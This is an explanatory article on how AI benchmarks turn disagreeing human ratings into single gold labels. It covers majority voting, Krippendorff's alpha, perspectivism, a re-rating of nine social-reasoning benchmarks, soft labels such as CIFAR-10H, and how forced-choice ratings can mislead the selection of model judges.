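# What AI Benchmarks Assume About Human Raters, and How to Measure Disagreement Instead

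## What does a benchmark assume about the people behind its labels?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models to compare them and track progress. Some benchmarks have answers that a computer can check. Others need people to judge, for example, whether a chatbot's reply is helpful or a comment is sexist. These people are called raters (often "annotators" in research papers), and each thing they judge is an item. Raters disagree, but scoring is simplest with one answer per item. Benchmark designers therefore usually reduce the ratings to a single answer, the gold label, and count a model as right when it gives that answer.

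*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer, and 13.0% used human ratings of the model's output. The 13.0% figure understates the role of human raters, since a stored answer may itself be the result of a vote among them.

### From ten ratings to one score

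In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a colleague's baldness to read out at the colleague's leaving party, and the chatbot supplies one. Ten raters read the exchange and mark the reply "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Six choose "acceptable" and four "not acceptable".

The response distribution for an item is the share of a population that gives each possible answer. The ten ratings provide a rough estimate of it, with 60% answering "acceptable" and 40% disagreeing. Aggregation is the rule that turns the ratings into one value. Under majority vote, a six-to-four split yields the gold label "acceptable", and so does a unanimous ten. Unless the designers also release the individual ratings, users of the benchmark can't tell the two items apart.

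A model that judges the same reply "acceptable" is marked correct. On a benchmark of a hundred items, all with this six-to-four split, a model that answers "acceptable" every time scores 100% without reading any of them. It would also score 100% if all ten raters had agreed on "acceptable" for every item, although 400 of the 1,000 individual ratings contradict its answers in the first case and none do in the second. A model that answered at random in the raters' own proportions, "acceptable" six times in ten, would score only about 60% on the divided benchmark.

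Majority vote is common. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Where several ratings had to be combined into one label, 34% of the publications reported using a majority vote, 14% had a skilled person settle the cases by hand, and 46% did not state their method.

Systems can rank differently depending on which labels serve as the answer key. In EXIST 2023, a competition in detecting sexist tweets, six raters labelled each tweet, and the organisers scored systems against both the majority label and the distribution of labels. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) reports that the team that came first on majority labels came only 14th to 16th on distributions. Output format may account for some of that fall, because the best score against the distributions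 was 57.3 for yes-or-no answers and 64.2 when systems could give proportions.

### From the score to a claim about the model

People care about the percentage mainly for what it suggests about the model. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. A company that announced 100% on the invented benchmark would want readers to conclude that the model has good judgement about what is acceptable.

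The quality the designers want to measure is called the construct. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, never of a test on its own, and Shepard (2016) describes this as the consensus definition after a century of argument. Reliability is how consistent the results would be if researchers repeated the measurement, with the same raters a month later or with different ones. A benchmark can be reliable without being valid. Ten raters who all took "acceptable" to mean "grammatical" would agree closely and give the same answers a month later, but their labels would not show whether a joke was acceptable at a leaving party.

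*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a four-level scheme from political science that shows where raters fit in the measurement process. The top level is the background concept, everything that people might mean by "acceptable". Designers narrow it to an explicit definition, for instance "would not humiliate the colleague in front of others". They then build instruments to produce the measurements, and these instruments include the written guidelines, the people who apply them and the aggregation rule. Choosing to hire crowdworkers, linguists or members of the group that a text is about is therefore a choice of instrument, and a different panel may produce different measurements. Designers often leave the upper levels vague. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of benchmarks defined what they measured,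 but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of validity.

A reader who goes from ten ratings to "this model has good judgement" takes at least five things for granted:

1. One right answer exists. The joke is acceptable or it is not, and either the four or the six have made a mistake.
2. A response shows the rater's judgement. Nobody clicked at random, invented a view on the spot, or picked one option when both seemed reasonable.
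3. Raters are interchangeable. Replacing a lenient rater with a strict one, or a rater with a full head of hair with a bald one, would leave the label as it was.
4. Everyone reads the question alike. Small changes of framing make this doubtful: in an experiment that Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe, people were less ready to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code forbade.
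5. The panel is large enough. If 60% of a population would say "acceptable", a random panel of three will still return a majority for "not acceptable" about 35% of the time.

### Tasks with and without an independent standard

The assumption of one right answer is sound for some tasks. If six out of ten raters say that seven times eight is 54, the answer is still 56, and the vote is evidence only about the raters. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, to illustrate the usual chain from construct to task to metric. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct number. Even someone who doubts that word problems capture mathematical reasoning can accept that the listed answers are correct.

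*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) distinguishes questions that a program or one careful person can settle, such as whether a software call succeeded, from questions about harmfulness or tone, which need several raters because people will often disagree. The joke's label can be checked only against human judgement. Whether the joke is "acceptable" depends on who is asked, so choosing the raters is part of defining the question.

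The border is less clear than this suggests. Fleisig and colleagues point to disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another, and over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". Written rules don't remove all disagreement. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people judged how AI agents had handled customers' requests. Even with the same policy document, they found it comparatively hard to agree on whether an agent had complied with it. A re-rating of nine benchmarks has compared their published answer keys with people's answers.

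### What an agreement coefficient adds

Researchers usually check whether their labels are dependable by measuring how often raters agree. Raw agreement is the share of pairs of raters whose labels match. Ten raters form 45 pairs, and on the baldness item 21 of them match (15 among the six and 6 among the four), which gives 47%. Raw agreement can mislead because two people who say "acceptable" to almost everything will match very often by chance.

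Krippendorff's alpha corrects for luck by comparing two rates of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For yes-or-no ratings, $D_o$ is the observed share of mismatched pairs when both ratings are of the same item. $D_e$ is the share expected by chance, when ratings are paired across the whole dataset regardless of item. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value suggests systematic disagreement (*Metric Hub*, 2026). *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) adds that alpha works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can treat small differences on a scale as less serious than large ones. Cohen's kappa, the other common coefficient, has a similar form but applies only to two raters who both label every item.

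Two invented tests show the difference that the correction makes. In each, two raters judge a hundred items and match on ninety.

| | Both "acceptable" | Both "not acceptable" | Split | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Lopsided test | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 |

In the lopsided test, the raters never marked the same item as unacceptable, so the low alpha is informative. But a low alpha can also mislead. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that alpha and kappa can be low when one answer dominates, even though judges match most of the time, so it also reports raw agreement, which seems right. Many evaluations report much less. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents gave no chance-corrected figure, though he chose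 the papers to cover known failures, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. The usual cut-offs also deserve less weight than they get. Krippendorff regarded 0.8 as reliable and anything below 0.667 as unreliable, but Klie and colleagues call such boundaries arbitrary and without theoretical foundation.

No coefficient of this sort can show why its value is low. The hundred items with six-to-four splits could have come about in two ways. In one, the same four people object every time because they think jokes about someone's body have no place at work. In the other, ten bored raters click through the batch, and the four who object change from item to item. Alpha depends only on how many raters gave each answer to each item, so it is −0.11 in both cases. Recording who gave which rating would distinguish the two cases, but it wouldn't show whether the four steady objectors held a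 stricter standard or had misread the instructions.

Disagreement in real data can have several causes at once. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines three raters' emotion labels for 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, too low for the data to count as reliable by the usual cut-offs. Some mismatches came from passages that plausibly carried two emotions, and others from raters who drew the line between neighbouring emotions differently. One rater also named an emotion for only 184 passages, compared with 1,593 and 1,369 for the other two, and blanks like these can be mistaken for disagreement even though they don't express an opinion.

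High agreement proves less than it appears to, as well. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce it.

### From error to information

For a long time, researchers treated disagreement as a fault in the data. They collected several labels per item to recover one true label, and blamed the differences on confusing tasks or poor raters. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the classic statistical version of this approach, which estimates each item's true label and each rater's error rate together. This improves on a majority vote. Suppose each of the six who accepted the joke is right 60% of the time, and each of the four who rejected it is right 90% of the time. If raters err independently and both answers start out equally likely, the odds in favour of "not acceptable" are $9^4 / 1.5^6$, or 576 to 1, even though most raters accepted the joke. But the method cannot show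 that an item has no single answer, because it assumes every item has one true label.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace the turn away from this view to Aroyo and Welty, who questioned in 2015 whether crowdsourced labels have a unique truth behind them. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed that people's disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another persists as more ratings come in, which random error should not do. By 2023, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile had formally stated the new position, called perspectivism, which holds that differences between raters are information and that datasets should keep them. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) describes a weak form, in which researchers preserve the individual labels, and a strong form, in which they also use the disagreement to train and evaluate models. The strong form still leaves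 open whether a model should cover the range of reasonable views, follow a chosen one, or express each view as often as people hold it.

One argument for perspectivism is that majority voting can discard some groups' judgments more than others'. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that majority labels agree disproportionately with white raters, and they argue that a member of an affected community may differ from the average rater because she knows more about what a text means. Another argument is that scores based on majority labels can hide differences between models. Bazaid and Zubiaga had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments for sexism. GPT-5.6 Terra and a group of smaller models trained for the task got fairly similar overall scores against the majority labels. Yet GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag harmless material, such as religious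 advice on modesty, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. Errors were more frequent on comments the raters had disagreed about.

Evidence also supports the older view. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) points out that some variation is plain misreading, and Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that raters gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Keeping every label keeps those errors. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's experiments, training on the full spread of labels brought the smaller models closer to the raters on contested comments but took them further away on unanimous ones. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes disagreement that a better design would remove from disagreement that follows from who the raters are. The two are hard to tell apart in a given dataset, and Fleisig and colleagues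 concede that perspectivist methods will see limited use until there are ways to filter out careless work without filtering out dissent. One promising method is to mix in control items that have only one reasonable answer. A rater who marks a death threat as acceptable fails the check, which doesn't depend on how they label contested items such as the joke about baldness.

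## Do benchmark answer keys match what people say?

Outsiders who have only a benchmark's gold labels can still ask new people to answer the same items. One research team did this for nine benchmarks of social and everyday reasoning (ten in the first version of the study). The tasks included recognising irony, telling jokes from non-jokes, judging whether an online comment is supportive, and inferring what a story character believes. Several came from BIG-bench, a crowdsourced collection of 204 tasks for language models.

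The team took 30 items from each benchmark and showed them to 117 participants, who gave 2,685 responses, about 23 each. Participants answered by moving sliders between 0 and 100 instead of choosing an option. An item with two opposite answers had a single slider, for example from "not supportive" to "supportive", and an item with several possible answers had a slider for each answer. Another slider recorded how confident the participant was.

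### How often people agreed with the key

| Benchmark | Responses per item | Chance, as reported | Agreement with gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 10 | 50% | 88% |
| BigToM (what characters believe) | 9.5 | 50% | 82% |
| Irony identification | 9 | 50% | 73% |
| Fantasy reasoning | 7 | 50% | 73% |
| Dark humour detection | 22 | 50% | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 11 | 50% | 72% |
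| Social IQA (everyday situations) | 6 | 33% | 68% |
| Ambiguous story task | 4 | 25% | 53% |
| Social support | 11 | 50% | 45% |

The average across the nine benchmarks is 69.7%. Counting every response equally, so that benchmarks with more responses weigh more, gives 70.8%.

Neither figure means that 30% of the gold labels are wrong. Agreement would be 70% if seven in ten people agreed with the label on every item, and a majority vote would then reproduce the whole answer key. It would also be 70% if everyone agreed with 21 of a benchmark's 30 labels and nobody agreed with the other nine, in which case those nine would misreport what people think. The team found some items that split the participants into two camps and others where most participants disagreed with the label. There are also too few responses per item to judge any single label with much confidence. The average is about ten,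 but the ambiguous story task had four, so one careless click can turn a tie into a three-to-one majority.

The results undermine a common reading of high scores, which is that the model answers like people do. If a model scores 95% on a benchmark where people agree with the key 73% of the time, it matches the key more often than people do, so some of its answers must differ from theirs.

### How a slider position became right or wrong

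To compare slider positions with the benchmark's labels, the team set rules for converting positions into labels. On two-way items, any position on the label's side of 50 counted as agreement. Where there were several sliders, the highest one counted as the participant's answer. Social support has three labels, so the team divided its slider into thirds: 1 to 33 for "unsupportive", 34 to 66 for "neutral" and 67 to 100 for "supportive".

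These rules discard much of what the sliders recorded. A participant who put a moral dilemma at 51 counts the same as one who put it at 100, and as the opposite of one who put it at 49. In one Social IQA item, Jan searches the house because she is scared that a robber could be there, and the question is why, with the options "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure". Most participants rated all three as highly likely, but only those who rated "was afraid of criminals" highest counted as agreeing with the key. The sliders recorded each person's response set, which is all the options that the person found reasonable, but the scoring reduced it to one choice again.

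Conversion can also make agreement look firmer than it was. One of the simple ethical questions concerns a man who often advocates his political views in public. The options are to try to change his views, beat him to death, or imprison everyone who shares them. Almost all participants rated persuasion highest, as the key does, but most of them scored it only between 50 and 80, perhaps because leaving the man alone was not an option.

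The scoring matters most for social support, where the team reported agreement below chance (45% versus 50%). The team defines chance as 100% divided by the number of options, which is 33% for three labels. A slider placed at random would also land in the correct third about a third of the time. The 50% looks like a mistake, and participants probably did better than chance, though worse than on any other benchmark.

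One social support item has the gold label "unsupportive", but participants rated it 69.4 on average, barely inside the "supportive" third of the scale. The average alone doesn't show how many of them agreed with the label. Ten people who all chose positions near 69 would produce it with nobody agreeing, and seven people at 91 and three at 19 would produce it with three agreeing. However the ratings were spread, though, most participants did not agree with the label. At most about 46% could have, and only if all of those people chose 33, the highest position that still counts as "unsupportive", and everyone else chose 100.

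The way these labels were made may help explain the low agreement. In *It's going to be okay*, Wang and Jurgens (2018) studied whether people who present as women online receive more support. They gathered 9,032 pairs of a post and a reply from Reddit, StackExchange and Wikipedia, and three trained crowdworkers rated each reply on a five-point scale. Wang and Jurgens averaged the three ratings and sorted the averages into three labels, with cut-offs two-thirds of a point on either side of neutral. These cut-offs divide the scale's range into equal thirds, so the re-rating team's cut-offs were fair. But that team applied its cut-offs to one person's slider rating at a time. Single ratings vary more than averages do, and that alone would lower agreement.

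Missing context is probably the bigger problem. The crowdworkers saw the post that each reply answered, but the new participants saw only the reply. One reply in the original data, "thanks chief", could be grateful or sarcastic depending on what came before. The original ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.766, which is respectable by the usual cut-offs. But that figure measures agreement about replies read in context, so it is little evidence that people would agree about the same replies without the post.

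### Human-level and human-like

The re-rating was part of a larger argument based on standards from cognitive modelling, the branch of cognitive science that builds computational models of how people think. The argument distinguishes human-level systems, which perform a task as well as people do, from human-like systems, which respond as people do, mistakes included. A pocket calculator is far above human level at multiplication, but it isn't human-like because it doesn't make human mistakes such as forgetting to carry a digit.

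Researchers need human data to claim that a model is human-like, because they can't establish a resemblance by measuring only one of the two things being compared. An answer key may not supply that data, because it may record little more than its designer's view. A model that matches such a key may resemble only the designer. In *Human Tests for Machine Models*, Kohavi and Weichselbraun traced how BIG-bench contributors developed their tasks from lay understandings of language, cognition and intelligence.

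The last premise concerns what a human-like system has to match. A cognitive modeller who wants to explain human memory would reject a model that never forgot anything, however well it scored. By the same reasoning, a human-like system should make the errors that people make, hold beliefs by degrees where people do, and vary as people vary. The re-rating team adds that researchers must say whether they are modelling one person or a population, since the two require different evidence. Suppose the same 60% of people answer "yes" to both of two questions, and the other 40% answer "no" to both. A model that answers each question independently, with a 60% chance of "yes", matches the population on each question. But 48% of the time it answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, which nobody in the population does.

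The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the third depends on what the system is for. Software that predicts pupils' algebra mistakes needs to reproduce them, while software that marks their homework should not. The re-rating team accepts that protein-structure prediction doesn't need to be human-like and that nobody should want models to copy racial prejudice, but says there is no clear answer about which other human biases are worth copying. So the conclusion applies only to benchmarks whose designers or users claim that a high score shows human-like ability, a claim Wang and Jurgens did not make for their labels.

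Other designers still can't ignore the re-rating. Human judgement is the only standard for qualities such as supportiveness, so even a claim of human-level performance has to rest on it, and human performance varies. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, dealt with both problems by not using an answer key. Their 2,046 participants each rated 50 of 4,407 everyday statements, saying whether they agreed and whether they thought most others would. A person's score combined how often they agreed with the majority and how often they correctly predicted the majority's opinion. Scores ranged widely, so the study ranked each of 35 language models among the participants instead of comparing it with a single "human performance". The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the participants, and 25 models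 fell below the human median. These models are now old, so the method is more useful than the ranking.

The method still rewards conformity. Of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed and nine disagreed, yet a model that disagrees loses credit. A respondent who always sided with the majority and always predicted it would score 100%, but such a person would be very unusual. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also compared whole populations, treating a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would do so. They scored each statement by how widely each population agreed on it and how well its members predicted that agreement, then checked whether the same statements scored high in both. The best models reached a correlation of 0.43 with people. Two random halves of the human sample reached only 0.60 with each other.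 Each half had about ten ratings per statement, similar to the number per item in the re-rating, so panels of that size give imprecise results.

### A divided population and an unsure one

The re-rating team's favourite example of human variation is the Dress, a photograph that spread online in 2015 because some people saw the dress as blue and black and others as white and gold. In *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) suspected that this split might come from the question, since people on social media had mostly asked each other to pick one of two options. So they asked 1,401 people to name the colours themselves. 57% described the dress as blue and black, 30% as white and gold, and 11% as blue and brown, which the two-option question didn't offer. When participants matched the colours against a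 full range, their matches clustered around the same three descriptions.

A majority vote would make "blue and black" the gold label and count the other 43% as mistaken. Keeping the percentages is better, but a model that output "blue and black, 57% likely" would match the population while resembling almost no one in it, because people who look at the photograph tend to see one pair of colours and are sure of it. When Lafer-Sousa and colleagues retested 28 people a few days later, only three gave a different answer. Still, 45% of those who already knew the picture said that the colours had switched for them at some point.

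The joke about a colleague's baldness can show what a percentage conceals. Suppose ten people rate how acceptable it is on a slider from 0 to 100 and then state their confidence. Three invented panels give the same average:

| Panel | Slider positions | Confidence | Average | Share above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | Six at 100, four at 0 | High | 60 | 60% |
| Unsure | Ten at 60 | Low | 60 | 100% |
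| Sure that it is borderline | Ten at 60 | High | 60 | 100% |

The average doesn't distinguish the three panels. A yes-or-no vote identifies the divided panel but makes the other two look unanimously in favour of the joke. Only the confidence ratings distinguish people who are unsure from people who are confident the joke is borderline. A developer might respond to these panels differently, for instance by having the chatbot ask about the colleague in the second case and offer a milder joke in the third.

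All three patterns seem to occur in the re-rating data. On some irony and fantasy items, participants clustered at both ends of the slider and were confident. Confidence was often low for social support, moral permissibility and fantasy reasoning. Many participants also chose the middle of the slider with high confidence, which the team takes as evidence that people hold graded beliefs and are not merely confused.

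That last inference is weaker than it looks. On items with several options, the sliders ran from "definitely disagree" to "definitely agree", and "definitely" already expresses certainty. Someone who rates an option 70 may mean that it is fairly good, or that it is probably right. If they mean the latter, a high confidence rating means they are sure of being somewhat unsure. A scale from "not at all acceptable" to "completely acceptable" would better separate degree from certainty.

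The photograph of the Dress gives poor clues about the lighting, so viewers' brains have to supply an assumption. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues hypothesise that people who assume bluish daylight discount the blue and see white and gold, while those who assume warm artificial light see blue and black. When they placed the dress in a scene with obvious lighting, most people gave the answer expected for that lighting. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017), in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, add that the disagreement surprises people because they don't realise how far their answer depends on their assumption about the lighting. Ratings of the replies in the social support benchmark may differ for a similar reason. Each participant had to imagine the missing post, and people who imagined different posts would rate the replies differently.

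### Soft labels before language models

Computer vision researchers were recording the spread of human answers before the current argument about language models. They call the result a soft label, such as "60% cat, 40% dog" instead of "cat". For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. They called the resulting dataset of soft labels CIFAR-10H. The dataset showed that a classifier could agree with people on the most likely category and still differ from them on how likely the other categories were. Ordinary accuracy is the same whether a program's second guess for a blurry cat is "dog" or "truck".

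The researchers then trained eight image classifier designs on single labels and on soft labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the pictures least like the training set. The gains were small, but accuracy rose for every design on every test set. Classifiers trained on soft labels were also much less confident when they were wrong.

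CIFAR-10H is good evidence that the spread of answers carries information, but it is weaker evidence about opinions because each photograph has a correct label, such as "cat" or "truck". Peterson and colleagues chose low-resolution images partly because people seldom disagree about sharp ones. Each participant also clicked only one category, so a label of 40% "dog" doesn't show whether the people who chose "dog" were certain or guessing. The re-rating team also uses "soft label" for one person's slider position, so a dataset with both kinds of label needs to keep them separate.

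### The five recommendations

The team makes five recommendations for benchmarks that are meant to test human-like abilities:

1. Check the gold labels against the answers of actual people.
2. Compare models with the whole distribution of answers in a stated population, using a measure of the distance between distributions, and look at how each person's answers hang together across items.
3. Let each person give a graded judgement and report uncertainty, instead of forcing a single choice.
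4. Start from a theory of the ability in question, including its parts and the behaviour that each part should produce.
5. Use richer tasks, closer to those people meet in life, and keep ambiguous items instead of deleting them for low agreement.

The fourth responds to benchmarks that test a broad ability with one narrow task. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, but many AI benchmarks test it mainly with versions of the Sally-Anne task, in which a character looks for an object where she left it, unaware that someone has moved it. Psychologists designed the task to find out when children reach a developmental milestone. A 2020 review by Beaudoin and colleagues counted 220 tasks and measures for theory of mind. The Sally-Anne story and its answer are also probably in language models' training text. Even perfect raters could not fix such a benchmark,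 because the gold label is already correct. The problem is that a correct answer doesn't show that a model has the broader ability.

For the fifth, the team suggests adding or withholding a piece of context and seeing how people's and models' answers change. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues did this with the lighting.

The re-rating directly supports the first recommendation. CIFAR-10H and the confident splits in the data give some support to the second and third. Only argument supports the fourth and fifth, because the team did not build a theory-based benchmark and show that it predicted anything better. All five cost money, and the team admits that the problem of collecting detailed judgements at scale is unsolved.

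### When people are the wrong standard

Sometimes the key is right and people miss the answer. One item in the dark humour benchmark asks how jelly differs from jam and answers, "You can't jelly a clown into the tiny car." The line is a pun on "jam" and plainly a joke, as the gold label says, but the team lists that label among those that don't match human intuition. Participants may have missed the pun, or they may have judged whether the line was funny rather than whether it was a joke. Changing the label to "not a joke" to match their ratings would make the benchmark worse. A study of how people hear jokes should keep both the key and the ratings.

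The Dress also has a right answer of this kind, because the garment itself is blue and black. Karlsson and Allwood (2016), in *What Is the Correct Answer about The Dress' Colors?*, asked 186 people in Sweden what colours they perceived and then what the correct answer was. On the first question, 80 people chose blue and black and 78 chose white and gold. On the second, 78 chose blue and black, 23 chose white and gold, and 76 (41%) said there was no correct answer. Of the 78 who saw white and gold, 28 believed the dress was blue and black, and all 28 had seen the photograph before. A benchmark that asked "What colour is the dress?" would mix reports of what people see with guesses about the garment's actual colour.

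Experts are a better standard than the public when a label depends on knowledge that most people lack, as the answers to a medical exam do. Social judgements can require training too. Wang and Jurgens had their crowdworkers rate politeness, agreement and offensiveness separately, to keep them from confusing these qualities with support. Untrained participants might well call a polite brush-off supportive. The trained ratings are the better key for measuring support as researchers define it, but the new ratings are better for measuring whether ordinary readers find a reply supportive, provided that those readers see the post.

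The result also depends on who the readers are. The team concedes that crowdsourcing platforms may introduce biases, and 117 participants can't represent humanity. Even findings about colour perception vary with the sample. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found that the odds of seeing white and gold rather than blue and black rose by a factor of 1.02 with each year of age, so they were about 2.2 times as high for a 60-year-old as for a 20-year-old. Karlsson and Allwood found the two groups almost equal in size, whereas the American-led study had found a ratio of nearly two to one. The samples weren't the only difference, though, because the Swedish participants chose from a list. The 69.7% is best read as a finding about one panel and 270 items. It shows that these answer keys can't be assumed to record what people think, but a different panel could give a noticeably different number.

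Finally, people can disagree because the question is badly worded. In one fantasy item, an alien learns that humans see only three basic colours and asks how they communicate with the Ghoosha, "the other major race on your planet". The question is whether humans can "not see" the Ghoosha because the Ghoosha's skin is coloured in two of those three colours. The label is "no", since humans would be able to see such skin. But a reader who has understood that the Ghoosha are invisible to humans might answer "yes" to "Can humans not see" them and pay little attention to the false reason that follows. Participants split into two groups on this item, which may reflect the question's grammar more than how people reason.

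The re-rating team distinguishes items where the evidence leaves the answer open from items where people read the task differently. Confidence ratings won't separate the two, since someone who has misread a question can still be sure of the answer. Rewriting the item might separate them. If the two camps agreed when asked "Are the Ghoosha's colours ones that humans can see?", the original disagreement was about the wording.

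## What is lost when raters must choose one answer?

Most people who rated the item about Jan and the robber thought all three explanations were likely, and the sliders let them record that. Many rating tasks instead use forced choice, where the rater must select exactly one option. Under forced choice, these people would have had to leave out two explanations they thought likely, and the data would look the same as if they had thought those two absurd.

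Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) modeled this loss mathematically in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. By "rating indeterminacy" they mean that an item has more than one reasonable rating, so even a careful rater may accept several. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a 2024 workshop paper, names two causes. A task is ambiguous when it gives too little context to work out what the speaker means, and vague when it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". The joke about a colleague's baldness can pose both problems. A rater who has to say whether it is demeaning may wonder whether the colleague makes the same jokes, or whether gentle teasing counts as demeaning.

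The team's practical concern was how developers choose a model judge, a language model that gives ratings in place of human raters. Developers usually compare several candidates with people on a sample of items and keep the one whose ratings best match the human ratings. If requiring a single answer distorts what people report, developers may keep the wrong candidate.

### From response set to recorded answer

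Suppose 100 raters consider whether the joke is demeaning. Thirty accept only "Yes", 10 accept only "No", and the other 60 accept both because they think the answer depends on how the colleague feels about being bald.

In the model, each rater starts with a stable response set, the options that the rater would consistently endorse when working carefully. The rater may report this set with an error, for instance by overlooking a possible reading. Under forced choice, the rater then picks one member of the reported set. In symbols:

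$$O = F(E\theta^*)$$

- $\theta^*$ (theta star) is the share of raters who hold each possible response set. Here it is 0.3 for only "Yes", 0.1 for only "No" and 0.6 for both.
- $E$ is a table of error probabilities. For each set that a rater might really hold, it gives the chance of reporting that set or a different one.
- $F$ is a table of picking probabilities. For each reported set, it gives the chance that the rater picks each option when only one is allowed.
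- $O$ is the result, the share of recorded answers that each option receives.

If nobody makes an error, $E$ changes nothing. If the 60 undecided raters pick "Yes" 20% of the time, the calculation is:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.42\\0.58\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.2\\0&1&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.1\\0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The 42 recorded "Yes" answers come from the 30 people who accept only "Yes" and 12 of the 60 who accept both answers. If 80% of those 60 pick "Yes", they supply 48 and the total rises to 78. The majority label then changes from "No" to "Yes", although nobody has changed their mind about which answers are acceptable. A line in the guidelines such as "if in doubt, choose Yes" might be enough to cause this shift.

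If raters could tick every option they found reasonable, 90 would tick "Yes" and 70 would tick "No" in both cases. The figures add up to more than 100 because 60 raters would tick both answers.

Errors can shift the recorded answers too. If ten of the 60 overlook the innocent reading and report only "Yes", the three shares become 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. With the 20% habit, the forced vote is then a tie. The same error also changes the response sets, reducing the number who accept "No" from 70 to 60.

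### More raters don't help

A developer who sees that 42% of raters chose "Yes" can't work out the response sets from that figure, even if they know that raters who accept both options pick "Yes" 20% of the time. Perhaps nobody accepts both, and 42% of raters accept only "Yes". Or perhaps 72.5% accept both and the rest accept only "Yes", so every rater accepts "Yes". Any mixture of these two populations would also produce 42%. Hiring a thousand raters would measure the 42% more precisely, but the share who accept "Yes" could still be anything from 42% to 100%.

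Guerdan and colleagues prove that, without rater error, the forced choices determine the response sets if and only if the task is fully specified. A fully specified task has as many options as there are response sets a rater could hold. A yes-or-no question has two options but three possible sets. The shortfall grows quickly as options are added, and a five-point scale has 31 possible sets.

The theorem is a problem for the advice to keep every individual label instead of a majority vote. Keeping the labels preserves disagreement between raters, but each label omits any other options that its rater accepted. Soft labels built from single choices, like those in CIFAR-10H, omit the same information.

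### How the worse judge can win

For example, suppose a developer has two model judges rate the joke many times each, since language models can vary their answers, and records the percentage of times each judge gives each rating.

| | Only "Yes" | Only "No" | Both | "Yes" under forced choice | Accepts "Yes" | Accepts "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 30% | 10% | 60% | 42% | 90% | 70% |
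| Judge A | 30% | 10% | 60% | 78% | 90% | 70% |
| Judge B | 42% | 58% | 0% | 42% | 42% | 58% |

Judge A rates the same answers reasonable as people do, in the same proportions, but usually picks "Yes" when it must choose one. Judge B never accepts both answers. Most people choose "No" when they must pick one, so the developer marks Judge A wrong and Judge B right. Comparing the full percentages instead of the majorities favors Judge B even more, because its 42% exactly matches the human figure.

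Using response sets reverses the order of the two judges. Guerdan and colleagues recommend squaring the gap between judge and people for each option, adding up the squares, and averaging the sums over all items. For this item, the sum is zero for Judge A and $0.48^2 + 0.12^2$, or about 0.24, for Judge B.

Judge A loses only because it breaks ties differently from the raters. If it had picked "Yes" 20% of the time, it would have matched them in both formats. The study's preprint has a similar worked example, but it contains an arithmetic error. One of its judges accepts only the second option 60% of the time and both options 40% of the time, so it accepts the second option 100% of the time, not 60% as printed. Correcting this raises that judge's squared error from 0.01 to 0.17, which strengthens the point.

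The team also proves that two ways of scoring judges can contradict each other unless a better score on one always means a better score on the other. The proof needs only one item on which the two conflict, so it shows that reversals are possible but not how often they happen.

### Filtering content and estimating how common a property is

How much a wrong choice of judge matters depends on what the judge is used for. Guerdan and colleagues studied two uses. In content filtering, a company suppresses a chatbot's output if it has some undesirable property. In prevalence estimation, people estimate how many outputs have the property, as safety testers do when they report what share of their attacks drew a harmful reply from a model.

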